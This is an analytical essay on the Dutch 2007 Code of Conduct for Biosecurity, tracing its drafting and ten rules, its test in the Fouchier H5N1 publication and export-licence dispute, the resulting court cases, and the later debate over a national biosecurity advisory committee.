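# The Dutch Code of Conduct for Biosecurity (2007) as a model of scientific self-governance

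## What the Code asks, and of whom

The Dutch Code of Conduct for Biosecurity is a set of ten voluntary rules that aim to keep life sciences research from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), which advises the Dutch government, adopted it on 29 May 2007 and published it that August. The rules cover teaching, research, publication, reporting, security and transport, and apply to universities, companies, funders and journals as well as individual scientists. The Code is a form of self-governance because the profession writes the rules and applies them to itself, without legal penalties.

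Few countries had anything similar at the time. In *Implementing biosecurity in (bio-)scientific research in the Netherlands*, a policy brief for the Rathenau Institute, Stemerding, Murdock and colleagues (2011) count the Code among the first national biosecurity codes. Koos van der Bruggen (2009), in *Science of Mass Destruction*, reported from a survey of the world's science academies that only the Netherlands had taken up the idea of a national code, although the survey summary at the end of the same chapter also lists one in Zimbabwe. The Biosecurity Office, the Dutch government's information point on biosecurity, still provides the Code as reference material in the researchers' section of its website, according to a factsheet from VU Amsterdam.

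### Background

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results, materials or methods someone could also use to do harm. Policymakers began to worry about it in 2001. That year, as *Dual-use decision making* recounts, Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed all the mice without immunity, all the vaccinated mice and 60% of those with genetic resistance. The work had a possible use in controlling rodent plagues, but because poxviruses are genetically similar, it might also help someone modify one that spreads among people. Later that year, an attacker posted anthrax-laced letters to US senators and media figures, infecting 22 people, of whom five died.

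Biologists already had rules about dangerous organisms, but nearly all concerned accidents. Such rules belong to biosafety, which keeps material from escaping a laboratory and making people, animals or plants ill. Biosecurity guards biological agents and knowledge against deliberate misuse. Rik Bleijs, who heads the Biosecurity Office, says in FHI's *Biosecurity begint bij bewustwording* that biosafety keeps bugs away from people, and biosecurity keeps people away from bugs. In *Biosecurity op het lab*, a set of training slides for laboratory staff, Vennis and Bleijs (2025) extend biosecurity beyond pathogens and toxins to sensitive technologies and equipment.

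Biosafety and biosecurity call for different habits. Stemerding and colleagues point out that biosafety depends on trust and openness, while biosecurity brings in distrust and secrecy. Researchers also have a personal interest in biosafety, because it helps keep them from catching what they study. Security measures offer them no such benefit and may limit what they can do.

The international push for codes grew out of the failure in 2001 of negotiations to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention with a binding instrument. The 1972 convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons but has no verification system. Rappert (2004), in *Towards a Life Sciences Code*, traces the new interest in codes to both the breakdown of these negotiations and the anthrax letters. In November 2001, after the United States had rejected the binding instrument, President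 Bush proposed national measures that included a universally recognised code of ethical conduct for bioscientists. A year later the treaty's members put codes on their agenda for 2005.

In December 2005, the 87 states present reached a modest agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct*, they cut detail from the British chairman's draft recommendations and removed a specific encouragement to governments to implement codes actively. Scientists would adopt codes voluntarily, alongside national legislation, and work out the contents themselves. According to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Biological Weapons Convention Conclude Meeting* (2005), the states agreed that a code should fit national law, be clear to scientists and the wider public, help people make decisions, have a broad enough scope, and undergo regular review for effectiveness.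 *The vital importance of a web of prevention* records that the treaty's Eighth Review Conference again encouraged voluntary codes.

Scientists had meanwhile produced a text of their own. The InterAcademy Panel, a global network of science academies, first considered writing a code for its members and then settled on principles that each academy could turn into one. The Dutch Academy belonged to the six-member working group on biosecurity that the Panel had set up in 2004. The statement from IAP (2005), which nearly 70 academies endorsed, has five principles:

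- Awareness: scientists should do no harm, consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, and refuse research that has only harmful consequences. A clear conscience is no excuse for ignoring possible misuse.
- Safety and security: they should follow good laboratory procedures, whether these come from law or from common practice.
- Education and information: they should know and teach the laws and policies against misuse.
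- Accountability: anyone who learns of a breach of the Convention should raise it with the appropriate people or authorities.
- Oversight: those who supervise research, or evaluate projects and publications, should promote the other principles.

The refusal clause covers very little research, because hardly any project has only harmful consequences, and the mousepox work certainly did not. The Dutch drafters would have to address research that has both benefits and risks.

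### How the Academy wrote it

After the 2005 meetings, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science asked the Academy for a national code. The Academy appointed a working group of four, with van der Bruggen as project researcher, which began by taking inventory of foreign codes and of Dutch and European law. *Development of a Code of Conduct on Biosecurity* (2008), a paper by the Government of the Netherlands for the treaty's members, reports that the Academy asked what a code would add to these existing codes and laws, and whether new or amended legislation would work better. The Academy concluded that a code was a useful way, though not the only one, to make people aware of dual-use risks.

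A larger Focus Group, with members from science, industry and government, commented on the drafts. It included the virologist Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu research later put the Code to its hardest test. Most members knew biosafety well but had never dealt with intentional misuse. Van der Bruggen records that they worried new measures might slow research, restrict publication, add bureaucracy, and make it harder to exchange biological agents with colleagues abroad. The working group tried to persuade them that the main purpose was to raise awareness and that it did not intend to prescribe new rules. After a workshop in March 2007, the Academy adopted the Code in May and presented it to the ministry in October. The minister passed it on to Parliament.

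Drafting the Code may itself have had some effect. Van der Bruggen writes that some Focus Group members went on to organise meetings at their own institutes, but admits that the circle was still small. Van der Bruggen worked on the project and gives no measurements of the effect. The account agrees with a point Rappert had taken from the literature on professional codes, that writers who favour codes often see their value in the process of writing and revising them.

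In the 1970s the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan worked on uranium enrichment for Dutch companies and universities, and Pakistan later built its nuclear weapons programme with technology stolen from the company URENCO. Van der Bruggen says this made both the government and Dutch scientists alert to the destructive use of science.

### Why a code of conduct

"Code" can mean several things, and the Dutch government explained its choice with a typology from Rappert, a sociologist who studied the treaty discussions.

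A code of ethics sets out ideals, and its usual weakness is vagueness. Rappert gives the example of the American Society for Microbiology, which in its 1985 code told members to discourage uses of microbiology "contrary to the welfare of humankind" but did not define the phrase. In 1970 the society's president had defended continued biological weapons research, partly because it might help prevent disease. Someone with that opinion could easily have signed the 1985 code.

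A code of practice is enforceable. It sets procedures within a system of professional or legal regulation. One proposal that Rappert describes would have expanded laboratories' existing hazard assessments to include whether the work is legal under the weapons treaties. Such codes have more force, but they can repeat existing law.

A code of conduct comes between the two. It gives guidance, raises awareness and encourages people to think about their own responsibility. The Academy chose this type, and the Dutch government named awareness as its main aim. Malcolm Dando, who studied biological weapons policy at the University of Bradford, also considered awareness the key element of the Dutch text, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Developments in Codes of Conduct Since 2005* (2008). In *Improving biosecurity* (2013), the Academy described the Code as its earlier notice to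 researchers that misuse was possible.

Choosing a code without enforcement carried a known risk. Rappert reported that most social scientists and ethicists who had studied such codes were sceptical of them. Some evidence suggested that the people concerned rarely consulted the codes or even knew that they existed. Critics also saw them as public relations, a way for a profession to put off stricter regulation. Rappert replied that a "lack of teeth" is a serious defect only if one expects a code to guarantee behaviour. That is fair, but it means expecting much less of a code. The Dutch government's own paper is a little inconsistent about how binding a code is. It defines a code as binding on the members of a profession, more so than guidelines, but then adopts a typology in which a code of conduct provides guidelines.

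### The target groups and the rules

The Academy addressed the Code to seven groups:

1. professionals who do life sciences research;
2. organisations and companies that conduct it;
3. those that teach and train life scientists;
4. bodies that license, fund, facilitate, monitor or evaluate research;
5. scientific and professional associations, and organisations of employers and employees;
6. organisations that manage, store or ship relevant biological materials or toxins;
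7. authors, editors and publishers in the life sciences, and administrators of websites in the field.

The Code is meant for a much wider group than most earlier proposals, which were aimed at bench scientists. This breadth makes it harder to tell who must do what, because the Academy wrote each rule as an instruction without a subject ("Screen for possible dual-use aspects"). Readers have to work out from the list of addressees who is responsible for each one.

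The Code's section on raising awareness has two rules. Teachers and trainers should give specific attention to the risks of misuse and to the limits that the Convention and other regulations set. Professional journals and websites should cover the subject regularly.

The three rules on research and publication are the core of the Code. The first is to screen projects for dual-use aspects, both when someone applies for approval or funding and while the work is under way. Funders and reviewers therefore do the first check, and the researchers and their institution must keep checking after that. The later checks are sensible because experiments produce results that nobody planned. Rappert had made the same point about American proposals for advance review, which he said were only as good as the reviewers' ability to foresee the results.

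If the screening finds something of concern, the next rule is to weigh the expected results against the risks. According to the explanatory notes that the Academy published with the rules, researchers should refrain only from work whose risks demonstrably exceed its benefits. This goes further than the InterAcademy Panel, since a project with real benefits can now fail the test. But the word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the work. That burden is heavy when the benefit is a future vaccine and the risk is a future crime, since people can honestly disagree about both.

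Under the third rule, on publication, authors, editors and publishers should reduce the risk that a paper on potential dual-use research unintentionally contributes to misuse. According to the notes, publication remains the norm and a committee of experts "could" settle doubtful cases, but the Code did not create such a committee.

Under accountability and oversight, anyone who finds or suspects misuse of dual-use technology should report it directly to the competent persons or commissions. This covers more than the Panel's principle, which refers to violations of the Convention or customary law. Employers should take whistleblowers seriously and make sure they suffer no harm for speaking up.

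The remaining headings, on communication, access and transport, have one rule each, and these fall mainly to institutions and companies:

- protect e-mail, post, telephone calls and stored data that concern potential dual-use research or materials;
- screen staff and visitors where such research takes place or such materials are stored;
- screen the transporters and recipients of the materials, in consultation with the authorities.

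In all three rules, the Academy put the word "additional" in brackets before the measure, which leaves each institution to decide whether its existing security is enough. Only the transport rule calls for consulting the authorities.

Screening people was delicate. Van der Bruggen warned that awareness should not make distrust the default attitude in a laboratory. He gave the invented example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who wants to fight disease back home but whom European colleagues see as a potential terrorist.

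### Who checks and who decides

The Code's explanatory notes leave supervision to the institutions, each of which appoints its own compliance officer. There is no central supervisor, though the notes suggest a national centre, and compliance officers have no inspectorate to turn to. For biosafety, by contrast, Stemerding and colleagues describe a system with a basis in law, in which biological safety officers work alongside project leaders and act as the link to the government inspectorates.

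Research funders could also encourage compliance with the Code. According to the same brief, government funding agencies agreed to ask applicants to refer to the Code in their grant proposals. Applicants could refer to it without following it, however, and the brief mentions no penalty for those who do neither.

The ten rules in the text that the Dutch government attached to its paper also set no penalties for a breach, although the government told the treaty's members that the Code contained suggestions for regulation and sanctions. Voluntary codes can carry penalties. Rappert cites a British parliamentary committee that in 2003 urged learned societies and research councils to enforce an ethical code by refusing membership or denying grants, which would have required no new law.

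The rules also don't define what counts as "potential dual-use" research, and a great deal of work in the life sciences might qualify. By contrast, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from the US National Research Council, named seven categories of "experiments of concern" for local committees to assess for security, and proposed a national board for the hardest cases. Such a list goes out of date and will miss things, but researchers can use it to decide when to ask for advice.

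The Code's most consequential gap is that it names no body to settle disagreements. If a laboratory judges an experiment worth publishing and its funder disagrees, the Code gives neither of them the final decision, although both belong to its target group and both have weighed the benefits against the risks. Rappert had warned in 2004 that a code would be of limited use if it left scientists alone to interpret contentious questions, and suggested that national or even international bodies might advise on the difficult ones. The Academy raised such a committee only as a possibility. The ten rules also do not provide for the regular review that the treaty's members had recommended, which might have shown whether a committee was needed.

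### The objection about malicious people

Critics often object that terrorists will ignore codes of this kind, and the Dutch side conceded this from the start. The Government of the Netherlands called it an illusion to think that a code can prevent abuse in all circumstances. It quoted a remark from a February 2007 meeting of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government on dual-use research, that a code "can make good people better" but probably does almost nothing about deliberate malice. The government listed physical security, screening, import and export controls and new legislation as measures to deal with malice. The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism had also set up task forces to strengthen security at research institutes.

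Van der Bruggen also argued that, given the nature of the threat, a code might do more good than stricter measures that hamper research. Dutch assessments put the likelihood of a biological attack very low, partly because making the agents takes sophisticated knowledge, though the damage could be immense. The Academy had dismissed the idea that any high school student could download a recipe for mass casualties as highly exaggerated. Van der Bruggen's argument depends on the agents remaining hard to make, and by 2011 Stemerding and colleagues were already warning that synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and systems, could lower the skill required.

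This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about terrorists, since nobody had proposed the Code as the only defence. But it does not help when well-meaning scientists, officials and editors disagree about a particular experiment. Van der Bruggen (2018) also acknowledged this in slides for a treaty meeting in Geneva, which said that codes contribute to awareness but cannot replace law and do not prevent conflicts over specific cases.

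## The H5N1 dispute and the export licence

The dispute began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced at an influenza conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people because their respiratory systems are similar, so the result suggested that H5N1 might one day cause a human pandemic. Christian Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, puts the death rate among confirmed human cases at around 53%, though the rate among all infections is probably much lower.

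In a speech on his H5N1 research, Fouchier called one finding "very bad news" and one of his own experiments "really, really stupid", according to *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, an Arms Control Law interview with Koos van der Bruggen that opens with a history of the case. The speech caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials on both sides of the Atlantic.

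### From Malta to publication

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent similar results to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, so the editors asked it to review the manuscripts, and it passed them to the NSABB. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. According to the Academy's *Improving biosecurity*, this was the first time anyone had advised against publishing a scientific article in full on security grounds. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that certain authorised researchers would still have received the details under the board's plan.

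In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this research. The World Health Organization (WHO) then held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February at the request of the Dutch and American governments. Most participants wanted the journals to publish both papers in full, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public. *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012), from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP News, reports that they also thought it unworkable to print shortened papers and share the rest with a select group. The participants were mostly flu and public health specialists, and one Dutch member of parliament complained that the panel had many virologists, some from Rotterdam, and hardly any security experts.

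At the end of March the NSABB looked at revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's paper in full, and unanimously for Kawaoka's. The six dissenters still thought Fouchier's paper would make misuse possible in the near term.

On 7 March, three weeks before the American reversal, the Dutch government told Parliament that anyone who wanted to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed an export licence. Fouchier objected. Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* that Fouchier was prepared to publish without one. On 19 April Van Gerven, a Socialist member of parliament, put forward a motion asking the government to lift its "publication ban" and "export ban" (Tweede Kamer, *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC*, 2012).

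Four days later the government brought thirty experts to The Hague, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of both journals. The organisers did not ask them for a recommendation. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest, and on 27 April Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for foreign trade, granted it. *Science* published the paper in June.

Bleker said that he had weighed freedom of research, health and safety, and had taken into account the NSABB's advice and the American decision to follow it. Fouchier said a refusal would have been "strange" after that, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). It is hard to tell how far the Dutch weighed the matter independently. Enemark finds it unclear how the government reached its decision, and argues that it had no data to estimate the risks and no common scale for comparing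 them with the benefits. The government had to rely on experts who disagreed.

Supporters of publication argued that health officials could watch for the dangerous changes in wild viruses, try to stamp out an outbreak early, and test vaccines before a pandemic began. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, doubted that surveillance was good enough to catch such a virus in time. Opponents feared that someone would use the paper to make the virus deliberately, or that less careful laboratories would repeat the work and let it escape. Fouchier and two colleagues answered that the methods were already in print. Enemark replies that a good paper gathers and explains scattered information, so a reader needs less time and skill. None of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air died, which made the paper look less dangerous but also reduced the value of its warning about a pandemic.

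### How the licence law worked

The government relied on EU Council Regulation 428/2009, which controls exports of dual-use items, meaning items with both civil and military uses. Applied to Fouchier's manuscript, it worked like this:

1. An annex lists the controlled items. The biological agents on it include highly pathogenic bird flu viruses of the H5 subtype.
2. The controls also cover "technology", meaning the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. A detailed account of how to make a virus can therefore fall under the law even if no virus leaves the laboratory.
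3. "Export" includes sending that information outside the EU by e-mail, fax, telephone or other electronic means. *Science* has its offices in the United States, so submitting the paper was an export.
4. The exporter needs permission from the national government, unless the information is already in the public domain or is basic scientific research.
5. In the Netherlands, exporting without a licence is an offence under the Economic Offences Act. For deliberate or seriously negligent breaches, the maximum penalty in 2012 was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

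No European government had applied the regulation to a scientific manuscript before. According to Arms Control Law, many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no legal means to do so, and they could assess the risk only through export control.

Andrew Pekosz, an American virologist, objected that export licences were for tangible things on a list. This fairly described past practice, but the regulation's text also covers information. The Australia Group, an informal body of states that coordinates controls on biological and chemical exports, had decided in 2002 to control transfers of knowledge.

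In CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), Fouchier called the list of controlled agents ridiculous and said that hundreds of papers a year on those agents would need permits. The list did not include H7N9, a bird flu virus that had emerged in China that year and had already killed 43 people. Fouchier and others were planning studies of H7N9, some of which might make the virus more transmissible, and he could publish them without a licence.

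It was also unclear where an export began. On 8 March 2012 Bleker explained the law to members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Tweede Kamer, 2012) records that he provisionally counted publication in a Dutch or other European journal as export too, because people outside the EU would read it. He admitted that this was open to discussion and that opinions differed among the colleagues he had consulted, including his German and British counterparts. Ormel, a Christian Democrat, said that by this reasoning a scientist would need a licence to publish in the local paper of Barneveld, a small Dutch town. He also asked whether Fouchier had already broken the law by sharing results at a conference. Bleker replied that this was possible but that he could not judge it. Later in the debate he said that he knew of no such conference.

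### What the courts decided

The Erasmus Medical Center filed a formal objection to the licence requirement. The government rejected it in December 2012, and Erasmus went to the District Court of Noord-Holland in Haarlem, where it relied on the two exemptions. It argued that the methods were in the public domain because other scientists had already described them, and that the work was basic research because the team had only wanted to understand how H5N1 might come to spread between mammals.

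The court ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. It read the exemptions narrowly because it considered preventing the spread of weapons a priority of the regulation. On the public-domain exemption, it found that the study went beyond known methods, and it took the willingness of *Science* to publish as further evidence that the findings were new. Publication is weaker support for the ruling, since researchers can reach a new result by known methods, so the court also needed its finding that the methods themselves were new.

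The regulation counted work as basic research only if it was "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The court held that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal. It added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because allowing this would undermine states' duty under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

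This understandably alarmed scientists, because nearly every experiment has a practical goal in the court's sense, and the team had made the virus to learn something about it. But Fouchier had also described the work inconsistently. Van der Bruggen points out that he called it fundamental in the licence dispute but elsewhere said it aimed at preventing bird flu or finding vaccines. Enemark sees a wider temptation for scientists to call a project applied when they ask for money and basic when they want to avoid export controls. The court had good reason not to let researchers classify their own work, even if its own test was crude.

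Erasmus appealed, and the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the judgment on purely procedural grounds in 2015 (on 18 June according to Enemark, on 15 July according to Arms Control Law). The court held that Fouchier had suffered no damage and had no legal interest in continuing, because he had applied for a licence and received it. The government should therefore not have considered the objection, and the district court should not have heard the case. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

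That August, the Dutch government told a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention that the proceedings had vindicated its approach. The appeal ruling hardly supports this, since it removed the only judgment in the government's favour. Still, little changed in practice. In October ministers told Parliament that the ruling left the export control system intact and that researchers had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD)*, 2015). Van der Bruggen thought most people took the same view. A scientist who wanted to test the law would have to go to court before applying for a licence or after being refused one, and the paper might wait for years. A scientist could also publish without a licence, but van der Bruggen doubted that anyone would dare.

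### A licence for named readers

Enemark's main criticism is that the law let the government only license the paper, after which anyone could read it, or refuse and censor it. He thinks neither option was satisfactory when experts disagreed so deeply about the risks. He proposes a "permit for targeted export", which would limit who receives the findings without redacting them.

The scientist would first get a preliminary permit so that a foreign journal could review the paper. If the reviewers found the work sound but the government thought open publication too risky, the scientist would submit a list of people outside the EU who needed the results for public health. The government would license and pay for the transfer to those people. It would also send the findings and the list of recipients to the Biological Weapons Convention's support office in Geneva, which would pass them to every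 member state.

Enemark prefers this to cutting out the methods, because other scientists need them to check the work. Secrecy could also make other governments suspect a weapons programme, or discourage poorer countries from sharing virus samples if they thought rich ones were keeping the benefits to themselves.

The Dutch had already done something similar. For the WHO meeting in February 2012, Bleker licensed Fouchier's team to share the technology with nineteen people, identified by name and position. A Dutch official supervised the meeting, and the nineteen had to hand back any information at the end. So the law allowed limited transfers, and Enemark's complaint holds only for publication. But nineteen people in a room are much easier to control than the readership he has in mind. Fouchier had estimated that he could share the findings with well over 100 organisations and probably 1,000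 experts, and Enemark concedes that recipients could pass them on. The WHO participants had called selective sharing unworkable. It is also odd that a measure against weapons programmes would send the findings to some 170 governments, though Enemark has reasons for wanting them informed.

Targeted distribution would reduce openness in any case, because scientists who were not on the list could neither check the work nor build on it, and a newcomer to the field might not be on anyone's list. The authors would also lose the credit for a paper in *Science*, and Enemark admits that this might drive ambitious people out of the field. He suggests giving flu researchers more secure jobs and having funders accept targeted distribution in place of publication.

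### The project under the Code

These events took place under criminal and administrative law. The Code had been in force for four years when Fouchier spoke in Malta, and its rules on research and publication had applied to his project from early on.

Van der Bruggen estimates that Fouchier requested and obtained the NIH money four or five years before the Malta talk, in 2006 or 2007, when the Academy was still writing the Code or had just adopted it. The Code's first dual-use check applied at this stage. Fouchier knew the drafts from the Focus Group, and van der Bruggen says Fouchier used the Code when he started the project. The Academy found that the investigators were "fully aware" of the possible dual use during design, application and funding, partly because they knew the Code. They went ahead, which the Code allowed unless the risks demonstrably exceeded the benefits. The Academy had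 no influence over the funder, a foreign agency.

The work then needed a Dutch permit for genetically modified organisms. Bleker told Parliament that this permit depended on whether the laboratory protected its staff and the outside world, not on the ethical or social value of the research. Erasmus upgraded the laboratory for the project, and American inspectors who visited in February 2011 and March 2012 found that it met strict US requirements for safety and security.

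The Code also called for screening during the research. This mattered most when the virus became airborne, a result that van der Bruggen says surprised the team. The result was much more sensitive than a proposal. Under the Code, the researchers were expected to screen the work again, but it did not specify whom they should consult. The duty to report did not apply, because it covered suspected misuse and nobody had misused anything. The Academy concluded that people had considered the dual-use question at several points, but that this had no consequences until publication.

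At that stage authors and editors were supposed to reduce the risk that a paper would contribute to misuse. The editors sought advice from an American board, the NSABB, under a procedure that leading journals had agreed in 2003. When the NSABB and the WHO meeting disagreed, the Code provided no way to choose between them, because the expert committee described in its notes had never been set up. Edith Schippers, the Dutch health minister, told Parliament that she felt uncomfortable having to look to the NSABB because the Netherlands had no such body. The decision fell to the officials who issued export licences. Van der Bruggen found no reference to the Code in either court judgment.

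Many people thought it strange that someone who had advised on the Code could then do this research. One can take that as evidence that the Code failed, because a scientist who knew it as well as anyone followed it as he understood it and still produced a paper from which the NSABB at first unanimously wanted details cut. The government had to threaten him with criminal penalties to get a say. The Code also left the weighing of risks and benefits to people with a strong interest in publishing, since a paper in *Science* can make a career.

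Van der Bruggen answers that this objection misunderstands the purpose of a code of conduct, which is not meant to rule on particular experiments. The Academy had already set this limited aim in 2007, so the argument was not made up afterwards as an excuse. No one showed that Fouchier had broken a rule. The WHO participants, a majority of the NSABB and the Dutch government eventually supported full publication, as he did.

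The second reading fits the text of the Code better, but the evidence that the Code achieved even the limited aim of raising awareness is thin. That evidence comes from van der Bruggen and the Academy, who produced the Code, and Fouchier is a poor test because he had commented on the drafts. Neither source mentions anything that the team did differently because of the Code. The Academy credited the Code with keeping the researchers well informed, but concluded that a code was not a sufficient basis for a biosecurity policy that all parties could support. In the Academy's small survey of potential users, some said that the Code was there to raise awareness of the dual-use dilemma, while others took it for an alternative to legislation.

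## What the Netherlands added after the dispute

In August 2012, two months after *Science* published Fouchier's paper, the junior minister for education, culture and science asked the Academy how to assess dual-use research and who should do it. The minister wrote that the Code gave no clear answer in specific cases, and that risky or politically sensitive research seemed to need a body like the NSABB, able in theory to intervene at any stage from approval to publication.

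The Academy appointed a committee of seven, with van der Bruggen as deputy secretary, and published its advice, *Improving biosecurity*, in December 2013.

### How far the Code had reached

The Academy included a short evaluation of the Code, although the minister had not asked for one. It judged the content satisfactory and found that researchers considered the Code relevant. Experienced researchers and team leaders seemed to know of the Code more often than younger researchers, such as PhD students. There were signs that the Code had reached only part of its target group. The Academy thought this might be due to how it had distributed the Code and to the few situations in which the Code applies.

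This is weak evidence. The Academy was reviewing its own work, called its findings provisional and its survey of potential users "limited", and did not report how many people it had asked or what share of them knew the Code. The finding about PhD students is more believable than the praise because it counts against the Academy. It is also more worrying, since the Code's first rule is about education. The small number of relevant situations is an odd explanation, because under the Code, applicants and reviewers are supposed to screen research projects in general.

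The Code's users disagree about its purpose, and anyone who thinks it replaces legislation will expect it to settle disputes like Fouchier's. The Academy thought a code insufficient on its own, but it wanted teachers, research leaders and funders to keep drawing attention to this one. It decided not to revise the Code. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that some articles would have read differently if written in 2013, but not differently enough to justify a new text.

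### A definition that includes the threat

The Code had left "potential dual-use" research undefined. The Academy now proposed that research is dual-use if it meets three conditions:

1. on current knowledge, it uses or can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse;
2. it involves an identifiable threat and a significant risk of misuse;
3. it can have serious consequences for society, including health, safety, agriculture and the environment.

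The US National Research Council had already defined such research by what it made possible and the harm that might follow. The Academy added that there must also be a threat, because it thought lists of agents and experiments were not enough. An American policy of February 2013, for example, combined 15 agents with seven types of experiment. Such a list can miss things, and it can also include harmless work on the agents it names. It also describes only the biology, whereas misuse depends on people's intentions and on political circumstances, which change. Van der Bruggen's example was that H5N1 research was no problem in a safe Rotterdam laboratory but would be extremely problematic in Damascus, where there was a war in 2015. The Academy conceded that location does not matter when deciding whether to publish.

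The drawback is that a researcher can check a list in a few minutes but cannot assess a terrorist threat. The Academy acknowledged that life scientists depend on intelligence services and other security experts for this. The extra condition could also exclude research that worries people. Dutch security services thought a major biological attack unlikely, so someone could have argued that Fouchier's experiment involved no identifiable threat and was therefore not dual-use. How much research the condition excludes depends on its wording. The Academy's English text requires a "significant" risk of misuse, while the government's Dutch summary requires only one that is not negligible.

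### Looking for a model

The Academy then looked for an existing arrangement that could assess such research. It considered several, including these:

- **Press notices.** British editors consult the government about information that might damage national security, and usually comply if it asks them not to publish. This leaves the responsibility with the author, but the system is entirely voluntary.
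- **The research integrity board.** The Dutch board gives non-binding opinions on alleged misconduct, and universities always adopt them. However, its cases rarely matter to anyone outside science.
- **Human-subjects review.** Medical ethics committees assess studies on people, and a central committee hears appeals and can impose binding rules.
- **The genetic modification commission.** It advises the government on the environmental risks of modified organisms, and a ministry then decides on the licence.

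The arrangements for human subjects and genetic modification came closest, since they deal with individual projects and also help to develop general rules. But both depend on knowing which projects to examine. People often dispute whether a study is dual-use, but rarely whether it involves human subjects or modified organisms. The Academy's own definition made dual-use projects harder to identify because it referred to changing threats. The genetic modification permit covered Fouchier's project, but the permit system leaves out institutions that work only with natural pathogens.

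### The proposed committee

The Academy therefore proposed a new body, the Biosecurity Advisory Committee for Research in the Life Sciences. It would have five to seven permanent members, including life scientists and security experts but no ministry officials. The Academy considered running the committee itself but feared that politicians and the public would see the Academy as an advocate for science. It preferred to have the Health Council run it, whose independence as an adviser to government and Parliament is laid down in law.

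Researchers, institutions, funders and publishers could ask the committee for advice at any stage. It could recommend that a project go ahead, go ahead on conditions or not take place, or that the results not appear in full. Nobody would have to ask, and nobody would have to follow the advice. If a researcher rejected it, the committee would take these steps:

1. reconsider the advice in the light of the researcher's objections;
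2. ask the board of the researcher's institution to come to an understanding with the researcher;
3. as a last resort, send the government its advice and the researcher's reasons, after giving everyone at least two weeks' notice.

The government would still have needed a law to stop anything, and for publication that law was the export licence requirement. So the committee would not have removed the cause of Fouchier's complaint. It would have given him someone to consult when the virus became airborne, and given ministers a Dutch opinion to compare with the NSABB's. Its main weakness was that it relied on researchers to come forward. The Academy admitted that not all of them would be aware of the risks, or able and willing to assess them.

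### The refusal

In December 2013 Sander Dekker, the new junior minister for education, told the Tweede Kamer that the ministries would work out their biosecurity plans during 2014. They took much longer. In August 2015 *Gain-of-Function Debate*, van der Bruggen's (2015) slides for a treaty meeting, reported that there was still no official response and that the ministries had failed to agree on a common policy.

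Dekker and Lilianne Ploumen, the foreign trade minister, responded on 19 October 2015 in a letter to the Tweede Kamer. They agreed that fixed lists were not enough and that assessment had to include context. They also admitted that the government had no authoritative means of steering risky research early on, and that the export licence came only at the end. Even so, they saw no added value in a new committee for the time being.

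The ministers wanted assessment to stay as close as possible to the research. Institutions already employed biosafety officers, who could learn about biosecurity with help from the Biosecurity Office. The foreign ministry, which now handled export control, had expertise in dual-use goods and could answer enquiries in advance. The ministers also said their experience with one-off requests for advice had been good.

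The Academy was disappointed. Its spokesman Erik van de Linde said in Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research* that he could not imagine foreign ministry staff being fully up to date on virus mutations. Van der Bruggen objected that dual use involves more than export control, and that the export control office and the Biosecurity Office are both part of the government and so not independent.

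The two sides argued again about whether to create an independent committee at a symposium in Amsterdam in October 2016. According to the Academy's account, Kees-Jan Steenhoek of the foreign ministry said that such a committee would depart from the bottom-up approach to biosecurity. His objection is unconvincing, because scientists would have gone to the committee voluntarily, while the ministry's licence requirement carries criminal penalties. Jos Rokx, who had coordinated the government's response, made a better argument. He thought it sensible to see whether existing procedures could do more before creating new ones, and Fouchier's was the only known case of its kind.

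### What exists instead

The Biosecurity Office opened in 2013 and had nine specialists by 2016. Vennis and Bleijs report that it runs lectures, workshops, webinars and an annual conference. It also offers an online toolkit that organisations can use to look for gaps in their security. Bleijs estimated at the symposium that an institution with well-organised biosafety usually has about 80% of biosecurity in place. The estimate supports the ministers' reliance on biosafety officers, but the rest may be the difficult part. The Office's own training slides list publications and communication as areas where biosafety and biosecurity can conflict.

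The Office also developed a self-assessment tool for individual projects. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes it. A researcher answers fifteen questions with yes, no or unknown before the project starts, and again from time to time. Most concern the organism, for example whether the work might make it more virulent, more resistant to drugs or harder to detect. The others ask whether people could misuse the resulting knowledge and what harm might follow for nature, the economy or society. Each question comes with published examples, and the one on transmissibility cites Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers. The tool also covers organisms that nobody would list as dangerous pathogens, such as yeast that turns sugar into opiates.

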